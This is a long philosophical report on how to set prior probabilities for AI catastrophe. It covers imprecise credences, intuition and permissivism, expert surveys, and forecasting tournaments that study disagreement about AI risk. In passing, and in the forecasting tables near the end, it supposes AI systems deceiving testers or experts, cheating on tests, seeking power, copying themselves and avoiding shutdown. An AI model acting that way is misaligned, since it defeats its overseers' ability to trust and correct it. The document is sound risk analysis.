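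Several philosophers have answered Elga. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that rule gives odd results elsewhere. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both, and add that Elga's reasoning, if valid, would also prove that any two goods can be compared. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine could turn down each in a sequence of offers and end up with something worse than either, but that wouldn't show they had a ranking all along.

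The bets do show that people with credal sets should consider related decisions together. Taking both bets has a higher expected value than taking neither under every probability in the set, so someone who considers both bets in advance has a clear reason not to refuse both. Elga's objection about plans still applies to anyone who has already refused A, and philosophers disagree about whether an earlier plan can give that person a reason to accept B.

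### Does the view leave altruists without guidance?

If maximality allows both a pause and no pause, it may allow nearly everything. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that it doesn't even require an altruist to prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets may affect population growth, which may affect technology, wild animals and the risk of extinction, and some reasonable credences imply that their total effect is worse than that of granting wishes.

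Some philosophers take this as proof that imprecise credences are a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that maximality works well for ordinary goals. Under every reasonable credence in the range, walking on the pavement is safer than wandering blindly in the road. Only the aim of improving the whole future for everyone leaves people without an answer, so he thinks that aim may be at fault. People can still choose for other reasons, such as a duty to stop a present atrocity or a rule against doing harm.

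He extended the argument in a series of essays on "unawareness", the problem that many consequences of our actions haven't occurred to us. According to PhilEvents' *CFP*, he concludes that an impartial altruist has no justified verdict on which of two actions does more good. The call invited critics to enter an essay competition in August 2026, with DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton as judges. Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) lists the winners among 76 entries. The judges had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000.

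Elliott Thornley's winning argument works within DiGiovanni's framework. In the pause example, maximality allowed the short pause. But the altruist could instead toss a coin to choose between a full pause and none, which gives an expected risk of 10.1% at one end of the range and 9.7% at the other. Under every member of the credal set, the toss is 0.05 percentage points safer than the short pause. So even someone with a credal set has a reason to reject options that aren't best under any member. Thornley suggests then picking an option that is uniquely best under some member. One judge replied, in a comment Aldred and Tremlett include, that being best under one member is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one member and terrible under another.

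Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under maximality a single member of the set can change the verdict, however eccentric that member is. He proposed measuring how far the set favours one option. One measure he suggested is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the pause example, a full pause reduces the risk by between −0.2 and 0.6 points, so its midpoint is 0.2 and its half-width is 0.4. Having no pause changes nothing, so its midpoint and half-width are both zero. The result is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5 in favour of pausing. A result of 1 or more would mean that the two ranges don't overlap.

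A judge doubted that the edges of our credences are clear enough for this, and DiGiovanni's example supports the doubt. He says that 42% to 66% or 50% to 70% might describe the person's credence just as well as 45% to 65%. Using 42% to 66% lowers the score to 0.33, and using 50% to 70% raises it to 1. All three ranges still favour a pause, so Vinding's measure gives more guidance than maximality even when its exact value is unreliable.

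The other second-placed essay proposed ignoring the total and asking whether each affected person has a clear reason to prefer one option. Under this rule, we should choose an option if at least one person would clearly be better off with it and nobody would clearly be worse off. The judges liked the reasoning but doubted that it would settle many real choices. Malaria nets, for example, seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. In the *cluelessness critiques week discussion thread*, a participant objected that such widespread cluelessness is hard to reconcile with instrumental convergence. If money and knowledge help with almost any goal, altruists should have some reason to gather them even if they can't foresee how they will use them.

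Other critics reject the framework and argue that altruists should act as if they had precise probabilities, even if they never write the numbers down. One of their arguments is that everyone has to act without knowing all the possibilities. People eat lunch even though they can't list every way a sandwich might kill them. Geopolitical forecasters also miss possibilities, and their precise forecasts still do better than chance. These critics think best guesses become less reliable gradually, from dice to elections to the far future, and don't suddenly become worthless at any point.

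DiGiovanni can accept the slope. He claims that credences become less precise as one moves along it, and that at some point the imprecision is large enough to affect the decision, though it never is for a decision about lunch. He also doubts that success in forecasting elections shows much about forecasting a world transformed by AI, where nobody has yet checked the forecasts.

The critics also argue that unknown effects should cancel out on average. If someone hides two piles of weights, you have no reason to expect the left one to be heavier, so you can treat them as balanced until you learn more. That works because you know almost nothing about either pile. The person thinking about a pause knows a great deal and has many unequal reasons on both sides, so no similar symmetry justifies 50%.

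Their best argument is that people can have good reasons they are unable to state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. If the person who would say "lower" when forced to guess about a pause has a similar ability, their guess is weak evidence and shouldn't be ignored. DiGiovanni accepts that such a guess can be evidence, but denies that it has to make the credence precise. The comparison is also imperfect, because mathematicians have spent years finding out which of their hunches were right, and nobody has had such practice with pauses in AI development.

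## Intuitive judgement as a source of justification

Most people who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe think about what they know until some figure seems about right, rather than using maximum entropy or a credal set. *Intuitionism about priors* is this report's label for the view that a considered sense of plausibility, not derived from any rule, can give a prior some justification. No philosophical school goes by that name, and the label covers several views that differ on what intuition contributes.

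### Seeming true, fitting together and being allowed

*Phenomenal conservatism* gives intuition the most direct role. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (Huemer, 2007) defends the principle that if something seems true to a person, they thereby have at least some justification for believing it, unless they have a *defeater*, such as a reason to distrust the appearance. If you seem to see a white cat on the sofa, you have some justification for believing that a cat is there, but you lose that justification if you learn that the cat is a hologram. Huemer applies the principle to memory and intuition as well as sight. It doesn't cover wishful thinking, as when someone is inclined to believe that they will go to heaven because they want to, even though it doesn't seem true to them.

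On this view, if building machines more capable than humans seems dangerous to someone, they have some reason to start with a higher prior, though the view doesn't determine how much higher. It also applies better to "this seems dangerous" than to "this seems 12% likely", since people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction changed enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its question.

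*Reflective equilibrium* gives a single intuition less authority. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever they are less sure of, until the two fit together. Suppose someone assigns every unfamiliar threat a prior of 50%. With ten independent threats, they would have to be 99.9% sure that at least one was real. That seems absurd, so they lower the prior for every threat to 0.1%. But 0.1% seems far too low for a machine that could outwit everybody. They might decide to give higher priors to threats with a plausible mechanism, then check what this implies for other cases, such as nanotechnology and honeybees. The resulting prior is better supported than a first impression, though someone who began with different judgements could follow the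 same method and reach a different prior.

Permissive subjective Bayesianism requires only that a person's beliefs be coherent. De Canson, who sets out to show the appeal of the strict version, describes it as the claim that rationality requires people to be logically omniscient (aware of everything that follows from their beliefs) and nothing more. This protects an intuitive prior from criticism but gives no one a reason to trust it. A coherent prior of 5% has the same standing whether it came from years of thought or from rolling a die.

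### Why intuition can't be thrown out altogether

People who distrust intuition usually want to replace it with a rule, but they accept the rule because it seems right. Jaynes chose one answer to Bertrand's paradox because he judged, without deriving it from anything more basic, that moving the circle slightly shouldn't matter. People also prefer simple hypotheses and require probabilities to match known frequencies because doing so seems reasonable. If intuition could never justify anything, these rules would be unjustified too.

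Huemer gives a general version of this argument:

1. People form their beliefs on the basis of how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if the person holds it because of something that really does justify it. Someone who knows good arguments for evolution, but accepts it only because a tarot reader recommends it, doesn't have a justified belief.
3. So if appearances can't justify beliefs, nobody has any justified beliefs, including the belief that appearances can't justify beliefs.

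The argument is meant to show that nobody can justifiably reject phenomenal conservatism, which is different from proving it true. A critic could trust some appearances and not others, but Huemer replies that the critic must then name a relevant difference between them, beyond the fact that the critic's own theory needs the trusted ones.

The philosopher Michael Tooley objects in *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* that the principle justifies too much. It implies that David Lewis had some justification for believing that other possible worlds are as real as ours, if that seemed true to him. Huemer can accept this, because the justification may be slight and other evidence may defeat it. But this helps little with priors, since people who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.01% and people who put it at 99.99% can both say that their figure seems right.

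In the discussion of *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni offers the sort of difference that Huemer asks for. When people choose basic principles of reasoning, such as a preference for hypotheses that posit fewer things, he doesn't know what they could rely on except what they endorse after reflection. But an intuition about the far future makes a claim about the world. It deserves weight only if there is reason to think it tracks the world, just as a thermometer reading deserves trust only if the temperature affects the thermometer.

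A commenter answered that the difference is one of degree. The commenter argued that people also have to rely on intuition to apply the preference for simplicity to tomorrow's sunrise, and that the sunrise and the far future both have something in common with cases where intuition has worked before. DiGiovanni conceded that nobody has a tidy theory of how to weigh such principles, but still thought that intuitions about the far future were too weak to single out one number.

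Intuitions about principles can also be wrong. It once seemed obvious that any condition anyone could state, such as "is red" or "is not a member of itself", picks out a set of things. Mathematicians gave up this idea only when they found that it led to contradictions. A mistaken prior on AI catastrophe is even harder to correct, because a prior of 1% and a prior of 50% can both be free of contradictions. DiGiovanni is therefore right to ask for some connection between an intuition about AI and the facts.

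### Can 1% and 50% both be reasonable?

Suppose two well-informed people have discussed AI for years, and one still puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 50%. *Uniqueness* is the thesis that for any body of evidence and any claim, there is only one rational attitude, while *permissivism* is the view that there is sometimes more than one.

In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism with an example from Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone who is wrong is irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that people who disagree rarely share all their evidence, because they have lived different lives. Schoenfield replies that palaeontologists get nearly all their relevant evidence from books and papers they can share. If knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio counted as evidence about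 dinosaurs, nobody could tell whether a palaeontologist or a philosopher was better informed. Schoenfield also doubts that reason could determine an exact threshold, such as seeing 28 black ravens, for believing that all ravens are black.

Roger White, who defends uniqueness, argues that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. If the evidence allows both belief and disbelief, then instead of weighing the evidence you could take a pill that gives you one or the other at random, and still end up with a belief that the evidence allows. Schoenfield answers that people have *epistemic standards* for responding to evidence, which for a Bayesian are their priors. Each person thinks their own standards lead towards the truth, so they have a reason to use them rather than the pill.

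Titelbaum and Kopec illustrate this in *Plausible Permissivism* with a "Reasoning Room", where ten people reason in different ways about the same evidence. On each question, nine reach the right answer and one gets it wrong, and nobody can predict who it will be. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, while a pill that induced a random answer would be right only half the time. But if two of them find that they disagree, one must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so each should drop from 90% confidence to 50%.

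Permissivism is convincing in that room because everyone's standards have a record of success. Neither the person who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% nor the person who puts it at 50% has such a record on this question, so their trust in their own standards again rests on intuition.

Someone can rule out absurd priors without knowing which of the remaining priors is best. Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes on a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Suppes considers it unreasonable for the man to start with a 2/3 probability that the next grapes are rotten, but won't say which probability would be best. (Laplace's rule gives 1/17, or about 6%.) *Impermissive Bayesianism* (Meacham, 2013) notes that the requirement to match known chances also excludes some coherent priors but leaves a great many.

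Each position has a different implication for the two people:

| Position | What it implies if they share all their evidence |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness, with a precise credence | At least one of them has made a mistake |
| Uniqueness, with an imprecise credence | The evidence supports a range, and both have been too precise |
| Moderate permissivism | Both may be rational, if reasonable priors can differ that much |
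| Extreme permissivism | Both are rational if they are coherent, as is someone at 99.99% |

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* explains that a defender of uniqueness can also deny that two people who disagree have the same evidence. People who disagree about AI will often have different evidence, since one may have spent years training models and the other years studying how institutions fail.

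Moderate permissivism seems the most plausible of these positions, but to cover disagreements about AI catastrophe it has to permit a very wide range of credences. Credences of 9% and 11% that a bus will be late differ by a factor of only 1.25 in odds, while credences of 1% and 50% in AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 99. The rules examined earlier don't exclude either 1% or 50%, so it would be hard to show that a person who holds either credence is irrational. But this doesn't help someone else decide which of them to believe.

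Under permissivism, one person also can't choose freely between the two numbers. Meacham points out that on any Bayesian view, a person's prior and evidence together determine their new credence. Someone at 1% therefore can't move to 50% just because 50% would be reasonable for somebody else.

### Intuitions that experience has trained

Some intuitions deserve a lot of trust. In a well-known case from the psychologist Gary Klein's research, a fire officer pulled a crew out of a house before the floor collapsed into a burning basement. The officer had sensed that something was wrong before working out what, because the room was hotter and quieter than a small kitchen fire would make it.

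Gary Klein had spent years studying skilled intuition and Daniel Kahneman had long studied intuitive errors, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuitive judgements. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting meet these conditions fairly well. Poker can too, despite its uncertain outcomes, because some moves reliably improve a player's chances. Long-range political forecasting and predicting the prices of individual stocks don't meet the conditions.

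Forecasts of AI catastrophe fail the feedback condition, because nobody has made many of them and found out which were right. It is also unclear whether there are regular cues. Without past cases, we can't tell whether a model that deceives its testers is an early sign of catastrophe or the kind of fault that developers routinely fix.

AI researchers may still have good intuitions about smaller questions. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs may sense that one is about to fail, or that a model has found a way to cheat on a test, and usually learns within days whether they were right. That experience could help them assess a premise such as Carlsmith's about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, but it is much less useful for judging how governments would react to a trillion dollars of damage.

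Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective experience is not a reliable indicator of accuracy, so feeling certain doesn't make up for a lack of training. Knowing that an intuition is untrained can be a defeater in Huemer's sense. He holds that even a careless intuition would justify a belief if people didn't know that carelessness causes mistakes. Because they do know this, careless intuitions usually justify very little. Similarly, people who learn that their intuitions about AI catastrophe have had no useful feedback have a reason to give them less weight, whether they feel dread or feel that the whole idea is far-fetched.

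### Debunking arguments in both directions

A *debunking argument* explains a belief by causes that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Suppose 95% of people who work on AI safety would be worried if catastrophe were coming, and 90% would be worried if it weren't, because people who aren't worried choose other jobs. Their worry has a Bayes factor of 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise someone's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 10.5%. This selection effect removes most of the evidence their worry seemed to provide, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

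Selection into the field is one of several reasons to discount worry. Fiction is another, because films gave most people a vivid picture of murderous machines before they heard any argument, and vivid events tend to seem more likely. But fiction can also make the danger sound silly. One expert in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* said the top misconception was that AI will "try to eliminate humans like many movies".

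In a community that admires people for taking AI risk seriously, members also have a motive to sound alarmed, because it helps them fit in, and others may copy them. If ten people reach the same judgement independently, and each judgement has a Bayes factor of 2, the combined factor is 1,024, but if nine of them copied the first, it is only 2.

Garfinkel argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that people stay worried about the threats they can't analyse. If he is right, their special concern about AI might largely reflect how hard it is to study, even if no one is biased. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Toby Ord admits that his case for AI risk is the most speculative one he makes for any major risk. As with the unmarked slot machine, the worry can still be rational, even for someone who expects to look over-worried in hindsight.

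There are just as many ways to explain away calm about AI. People tend to assume that life will go on as usual and to underrate disasters they have never experienced, which psychologists call *normalcy bias*. People who build AI for a living have a financial reason to find it safe. Others avoid the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic because it is strange or would demand too much of them.

Gowers describes the last of these from experience. Part of him "had been actively resisting" thinking about extinction by AI, because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. He had avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could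 read it without becoming a vegetarian. His reluctance makes his earlier lack of worry poor evidence that AI is safe, though it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

Learning where a belief came from doesn't always undermine it. Schoenfield has a religious friend who was troubled that she would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield argues that this discovery shouldn't trouble someone who formed their belief rationally if the evidence permits several attitudes, but that it may be a reason to become much less confident if the evidence permits only one. A researcher worried about AI might similarly realise that they would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if they had trained in a different department. If the departments teach different but reasonable standards of reasoning, Schoenfield's defence could apply. It doesn't cover the effects of a salary or a fear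 of ridicule, because those aren't standards of reasoning.

Judgements that go against these pressures deserve more weight. A warning about AI from an engineer whose shares would lose value if AI seemed dangerous is better evidence of danger than the same warning from an employee of an AI safety charity. Similarly, if a safety researcher concludes that the field is unnecessary, that is better evidence of safety than a salesperson's assurance from an AI company.

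### A survey of experts' beliefs

Severin Field's 2025 survey asked whether scepticism among experts comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them were:

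| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a person can think a 2% risk is worth worrying about and also think that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

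Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters: some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

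The evidence for that is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary. And sceptics could point out that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

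Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages had a statistically significant effect on beliefs. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but the passages were short and only 87 people continued past this stage of the survey, about 22 for each passage.

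The sample has other limits. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't answer, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. All nine averages published for this group are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that it had only seven people. The survey shows a large gap between this group and everyone else, but it can't show whether knowledge, selection or friendship with other worried people caused it.

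### When the gut and the argument disagree

A person's own intuitions can also conflict. Someone may accept an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and even change careers because of it, while the danger still feels unreal. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* describes how such a person can become more worried when a new AI system appears, even though it is about as capable as they had predicted. This happens because they hadn't taken their stated beliefs seriously at a gut level.

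In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith examines this problem and explains that he now gives less weight to his gut, which was more sceptical than his arguments. He also points out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding of Bayes' rule, a rational person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move. Only the probability-weighted average of their possible future credences has to equal their current credence, so a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. For example, someone at 10% might think there is an 80% chance that the next model will be impressive, raising their credence to 12%, and a 20% chance that it will disappoint, lowering it to 2%. They should expect a rise, but the average is still 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2%, or 10%.

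The same rule limits how large a likely rise can be. If a person's credence is *p* now, the probability *q* that it will later be at least *r* must satisfy

$$q\le \frac{p}{r}$$

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% can therefore give at most a 2% chance that their estimate will be 50% or higher next year. If they think there is an 80% chance that they will soon meet an AI capable enough to raise their estimate to 50%, their estimate should already be 40% or more.

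This applies only if the later credence would be a reasonable response to evidence. A person who expects to be afraid of the dark after watching a horror film shouldn't start believing in ghosts beforehand. Some of the fear people feel when they meet a powerful AI might also not be a reasonable response to evidence. If so, they have no reason to adopt it in advance.

Intuition can also be a good reason to resist an argument. Anyone who sees an apparent proof that 1 equals 2 should reject it, even before finding the line that divides by zero. A sceptic may similarly distrust the case for AI catastrophe because long, abstract arguments about unprecedented events have often failed, and can reasonably include that record in their estimate. Feeling calm only because the dangerous systems don't exist yet is not as good a reason if the sceptic already expects somebody to build them. One way to tell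 which reason is behind the intuition is to write down, before the next model comes out, what it will probably be able to do and how much each possible result should change the estimate.

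## Whether evidence or a forecasting record can correct a prior

The usual Bayesian reply to the complaint that priors are arbitrary is that the choice of prior stops mattering with enough shared evidence. If people wrote down in advance how each result should change their estimates, and then waited for the results, they might end up agreeing even if they started with different priors.

### How shared evidence brings opinions together

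Suppose a bag of red and blue balls is either 60% red or 40% red. People repeatedly draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by a Bayes factor of 60/40, or 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. A sceptic starts out 0.1% confident that the bag is mostly red, and a worrier starts at 50%. If the bag really is mostly red, about 170 draws will typically produce a combined Bayes factor of a million, which raises the sceptic's credence to 99.9% and the worrier's to 99.9999%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 999, but they would now make the same decision in almost any situation.

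Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that this happens with repeated observations like these draws. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem, which doesn't require the observations to resemble one another. Under its conditions, two people can each be certain that their forecasts of everything they have yet to observe will become as close as anyone likes. Results of this kind, called *convergence theorems*, rest on several conditions:

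- Neither person gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible. This includes claims about the whole endless series of observations.
- Both see the same evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule.
- The evidence keeps coming for ever. The theorems set no deadline for agreement.
- For two people to agree about a hypothesis, and not only about what they will observe next, the evidence must eventually distinguish it from the alternatives. Drawing balls is useless if both bags are half red.

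Nielsen and Stewart proved that when people violate the first condition, their opinions can diverge permanently even if they see the same evidence. Most disputes about AI catastrophe seem to meet this condition, since a person who puts the probability at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% both consider catastrophe possible. The last two conditions are a bigger problem. A sceptic and a worrier who disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 will certainly agree in 2101 if they are still alive, but the theorems don't guarantee that they will agree any earlier.

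### Why quiet years count for little

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that evidence about AI can't correct priors about AI catastrophe. It calls a probability *canonical* if, given the available evidence, it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance of a huge asteroid strike is canonical, although nobody has watched one happen, because routine observations of orbits are direct evidence about it and lead every reasonable model to a similar figure. The chance of AI catastrophe is *non-canonical*, according to the essay, because a theory that predicts disaster and a theory that predicts safety both fit everything seen so far. The Bayes factor between them therefore stays close to 1, so people keep the priors they started with.

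Ten years without a disaster should change a prior only slightly. Suppose that a catastrophe this century, if there is one, is equally likely to come in any of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The probability of ten safe years is then 64/74, or 86%, if a catastrophe is coming, and 100% if it isn't. Ten safe years would therefore lower the worrier's probability of catastrophe from 50% to 46%, and the sceptic's from 0.1% to 0.09%. If a catastrophe requires AI far more capable than today's, safe years before such AI exists are even weaker evidence.

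The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. That is true only of a theory that includes no dates. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe this century at 50% and expects 80% of that risk to fall before 2037, ten safe years have a Bayes factor of 0.2 and lower the probability to 17%. Someone who keeps postponing the expected date can avoid this correction, but only by giving up the original forecast.

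### One event, two directions

The essay's second argument is that people with different theories of AI often disagree about what an event means, whereas the sceptic and the worrier in the bag example agreed about what a red ball meant. For example, the model that finds many security flaws could widen the gap between a believer in the surgery story and a believer in the asteroid story.

The essay compares the gap to a random walk. The sceptic's and worrier's odds differ by a factor of 999, which is about ten doublings. Suppose each new event either halves that factor or doubles it. If every event halves it, they agree after about ten events. If 60% of events halve it and 40% double it, they need about 50 events on average, or about 500 if the split is 51% to 49%. If most events double it, they will probably never agree.

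Bayes' rule limits how freely people can interpret events to fit their own views. Someone who would raise their estimate of the risk if many security flaws were discovered must also lower it if none were found, because their present credence has to equal the average of their possible later ones. A person who would have become more worried either way is making a mistake, and to catch it we have to ask them how they would respond to each result before it comes in.

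The essay's remedy relies on this. It recommends that the two sides look for *agreed precursors*, events that both expect before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human direction. They must also agree in advance which way each event would shift their views. This is good advice, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already spent two months in 2023 trying something like it, because an earlier and larger exercise had failed to bring participants' views closer together.

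### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and also written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to collect a prize, it paid bonuses to people who predicted well what the other participants would say. These were the median estimates for 2100, with catastrophe meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years:

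| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

(In the last two rows, the experts are specialists in AI.)

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The experts also disagreed with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

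Participants who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the format for some of the stubbornness. They had debated with mostly anonymous teammates through written comments. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by the time it came. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

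Another result suggests that some of the disagreement about AI existed before the participants had thought about AI. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Evidence about neural networks can't explain why someone is more worried about nuclear war, but a general belief about how fragile civilisation is could, and so could temperament. One commenter proposed giving the participants personality tests.

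### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

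They estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population under 1 million or world output under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the ratio between the two medians' odds fell from about 333 to about 208. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

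Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The gap also wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of people.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that an argument's failure to move smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. It is some sign, but the institute had chosen these sceptics partly because they put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% after months of discussion in the earlier tournament, so they were likely to resist the arguments again. The result also doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, which are about evidence, because the participants mostly exchanged arguments and learned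 few new facts about AI.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

The main task was to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change the participants' estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful a question was by its *value of information*. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event. The value of learning whether C happens is

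$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C),P(U)\big)+P(\text{not-}C)\,D\big(P(U\mid \text{not-}C),P(U)\big)$$

where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) measures how far a credence has moved from *b* to *a*. An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would change the person's mind a lot. Suppose someone at 20% gives an event a 35% chance, and would move to 28% if it happened and about 16% if it didn't. That sounds like an important question, and it would have ranked among the concerned group's best. Yet it provides only 2% of the information they would get from an oracle that told them whether the catastrophe will happen.

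The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. Consider the pair of participants for whom its effect was typical, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

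| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. If it came, the gap between their forecasts would grow from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If it didn't, Yael would lower her forecast and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Taking 22% as a compromise probability, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best question that 22 people could find in two months would therefore narrow the gap by only about one point on average.

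### What the two sides predict differently

The same forecasts directly test the claim that evidence about AI has a Bayes factor near 1. If the concerned group gave an event a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%, the event is 25 times as probable on the concerned outlook as on the sceptical one, which is a Bayes factor of 25. The last two columns below show factors calculated this way from the groups' medians. A factor above 1 favours the concerned outlook.

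| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor if it happens | Factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |
| Developers try to disable a costly system of their own after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 | 0.86 |
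| A leading model proves able to deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% | 5% | 3 | 0.89 |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The essay is therefore wrong about some possible evidence. A single clear finding in the first row would count heavily against the sceptics' outlook, though the absence of such events would be much weaker evidence against the concerned one. If none of the first four events happened by 2030, and they were independent, the combined factor would be about 0.43. Someone who had given the two outlooks equal probability would then give the concerned one 30%. But the four events would tend to happen together or not at all, so the true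 factor is closer to 1. No AI incident in 2025 or 2026 killed anything like 10,000 people, but with four years left, that is barely evidence for either side.

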